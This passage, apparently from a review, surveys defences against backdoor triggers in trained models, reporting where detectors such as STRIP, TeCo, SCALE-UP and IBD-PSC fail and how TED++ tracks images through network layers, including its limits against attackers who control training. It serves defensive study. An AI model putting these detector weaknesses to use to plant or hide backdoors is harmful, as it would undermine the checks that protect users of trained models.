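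These methods often perform poorly outside the conditions they were designed for. When Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT on transformers, TeCo and SCALE-UP flagged between 31% and 65% of clean images. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that STRIP and TeCo were ineffective on networks that label each pixel of an image. *IDEA* (2026) tested detectors on models that operate a computer from screenshots. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% of steps with other kinds of trigger. SCALE-UP flagged nothing, because its scores take only a few values and the threshold fell on the highest one.

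Uneven class sizes in the training data are a further problem. In *RPP* (2026), IBD-PSC detected between 69% and 99% of triggered images across ten attacks when all classes were the same size, but only 30% to 56% when the classes were severely imbalanced. STRIP did worse in both cases.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows an image through the network's layers instead of altering it. At each layer, the method ranks a set of clean images by how similar their internal values are to those of the incoming image, then records the rank of the most similar image from the predicted class. A real speed-limit sign should be near other speed-limit signs at every layer, while a stop sign with a trigger should start near other stop signs and move to the speed-limit signs only in later layers.

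An earlier method, TED, used these ranks alone, but a triggered image can be far from every clean image and still have a clean image from the target class as its nearest neighbour. TED++ therefore measures how widely the clean images spread at each layer and gives any image outside that range the worst possible rank. It flags an image whose sequence of ranks does not fit the pattern learned from clean images.

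Le and colleagues report that TED++ achieves near-perfect detection with only five clean images per class. They score each method by the probability that it rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. TED++ beat the next-best method by up to 14%. On CIFAR10, TED scored below 0.7 with fewer than 100 clean images in total.

The TED++ tests included attacks designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. However, the attacker in these tests could only poison the training data, and could not run the training to shape the internal values that TED++ reads.
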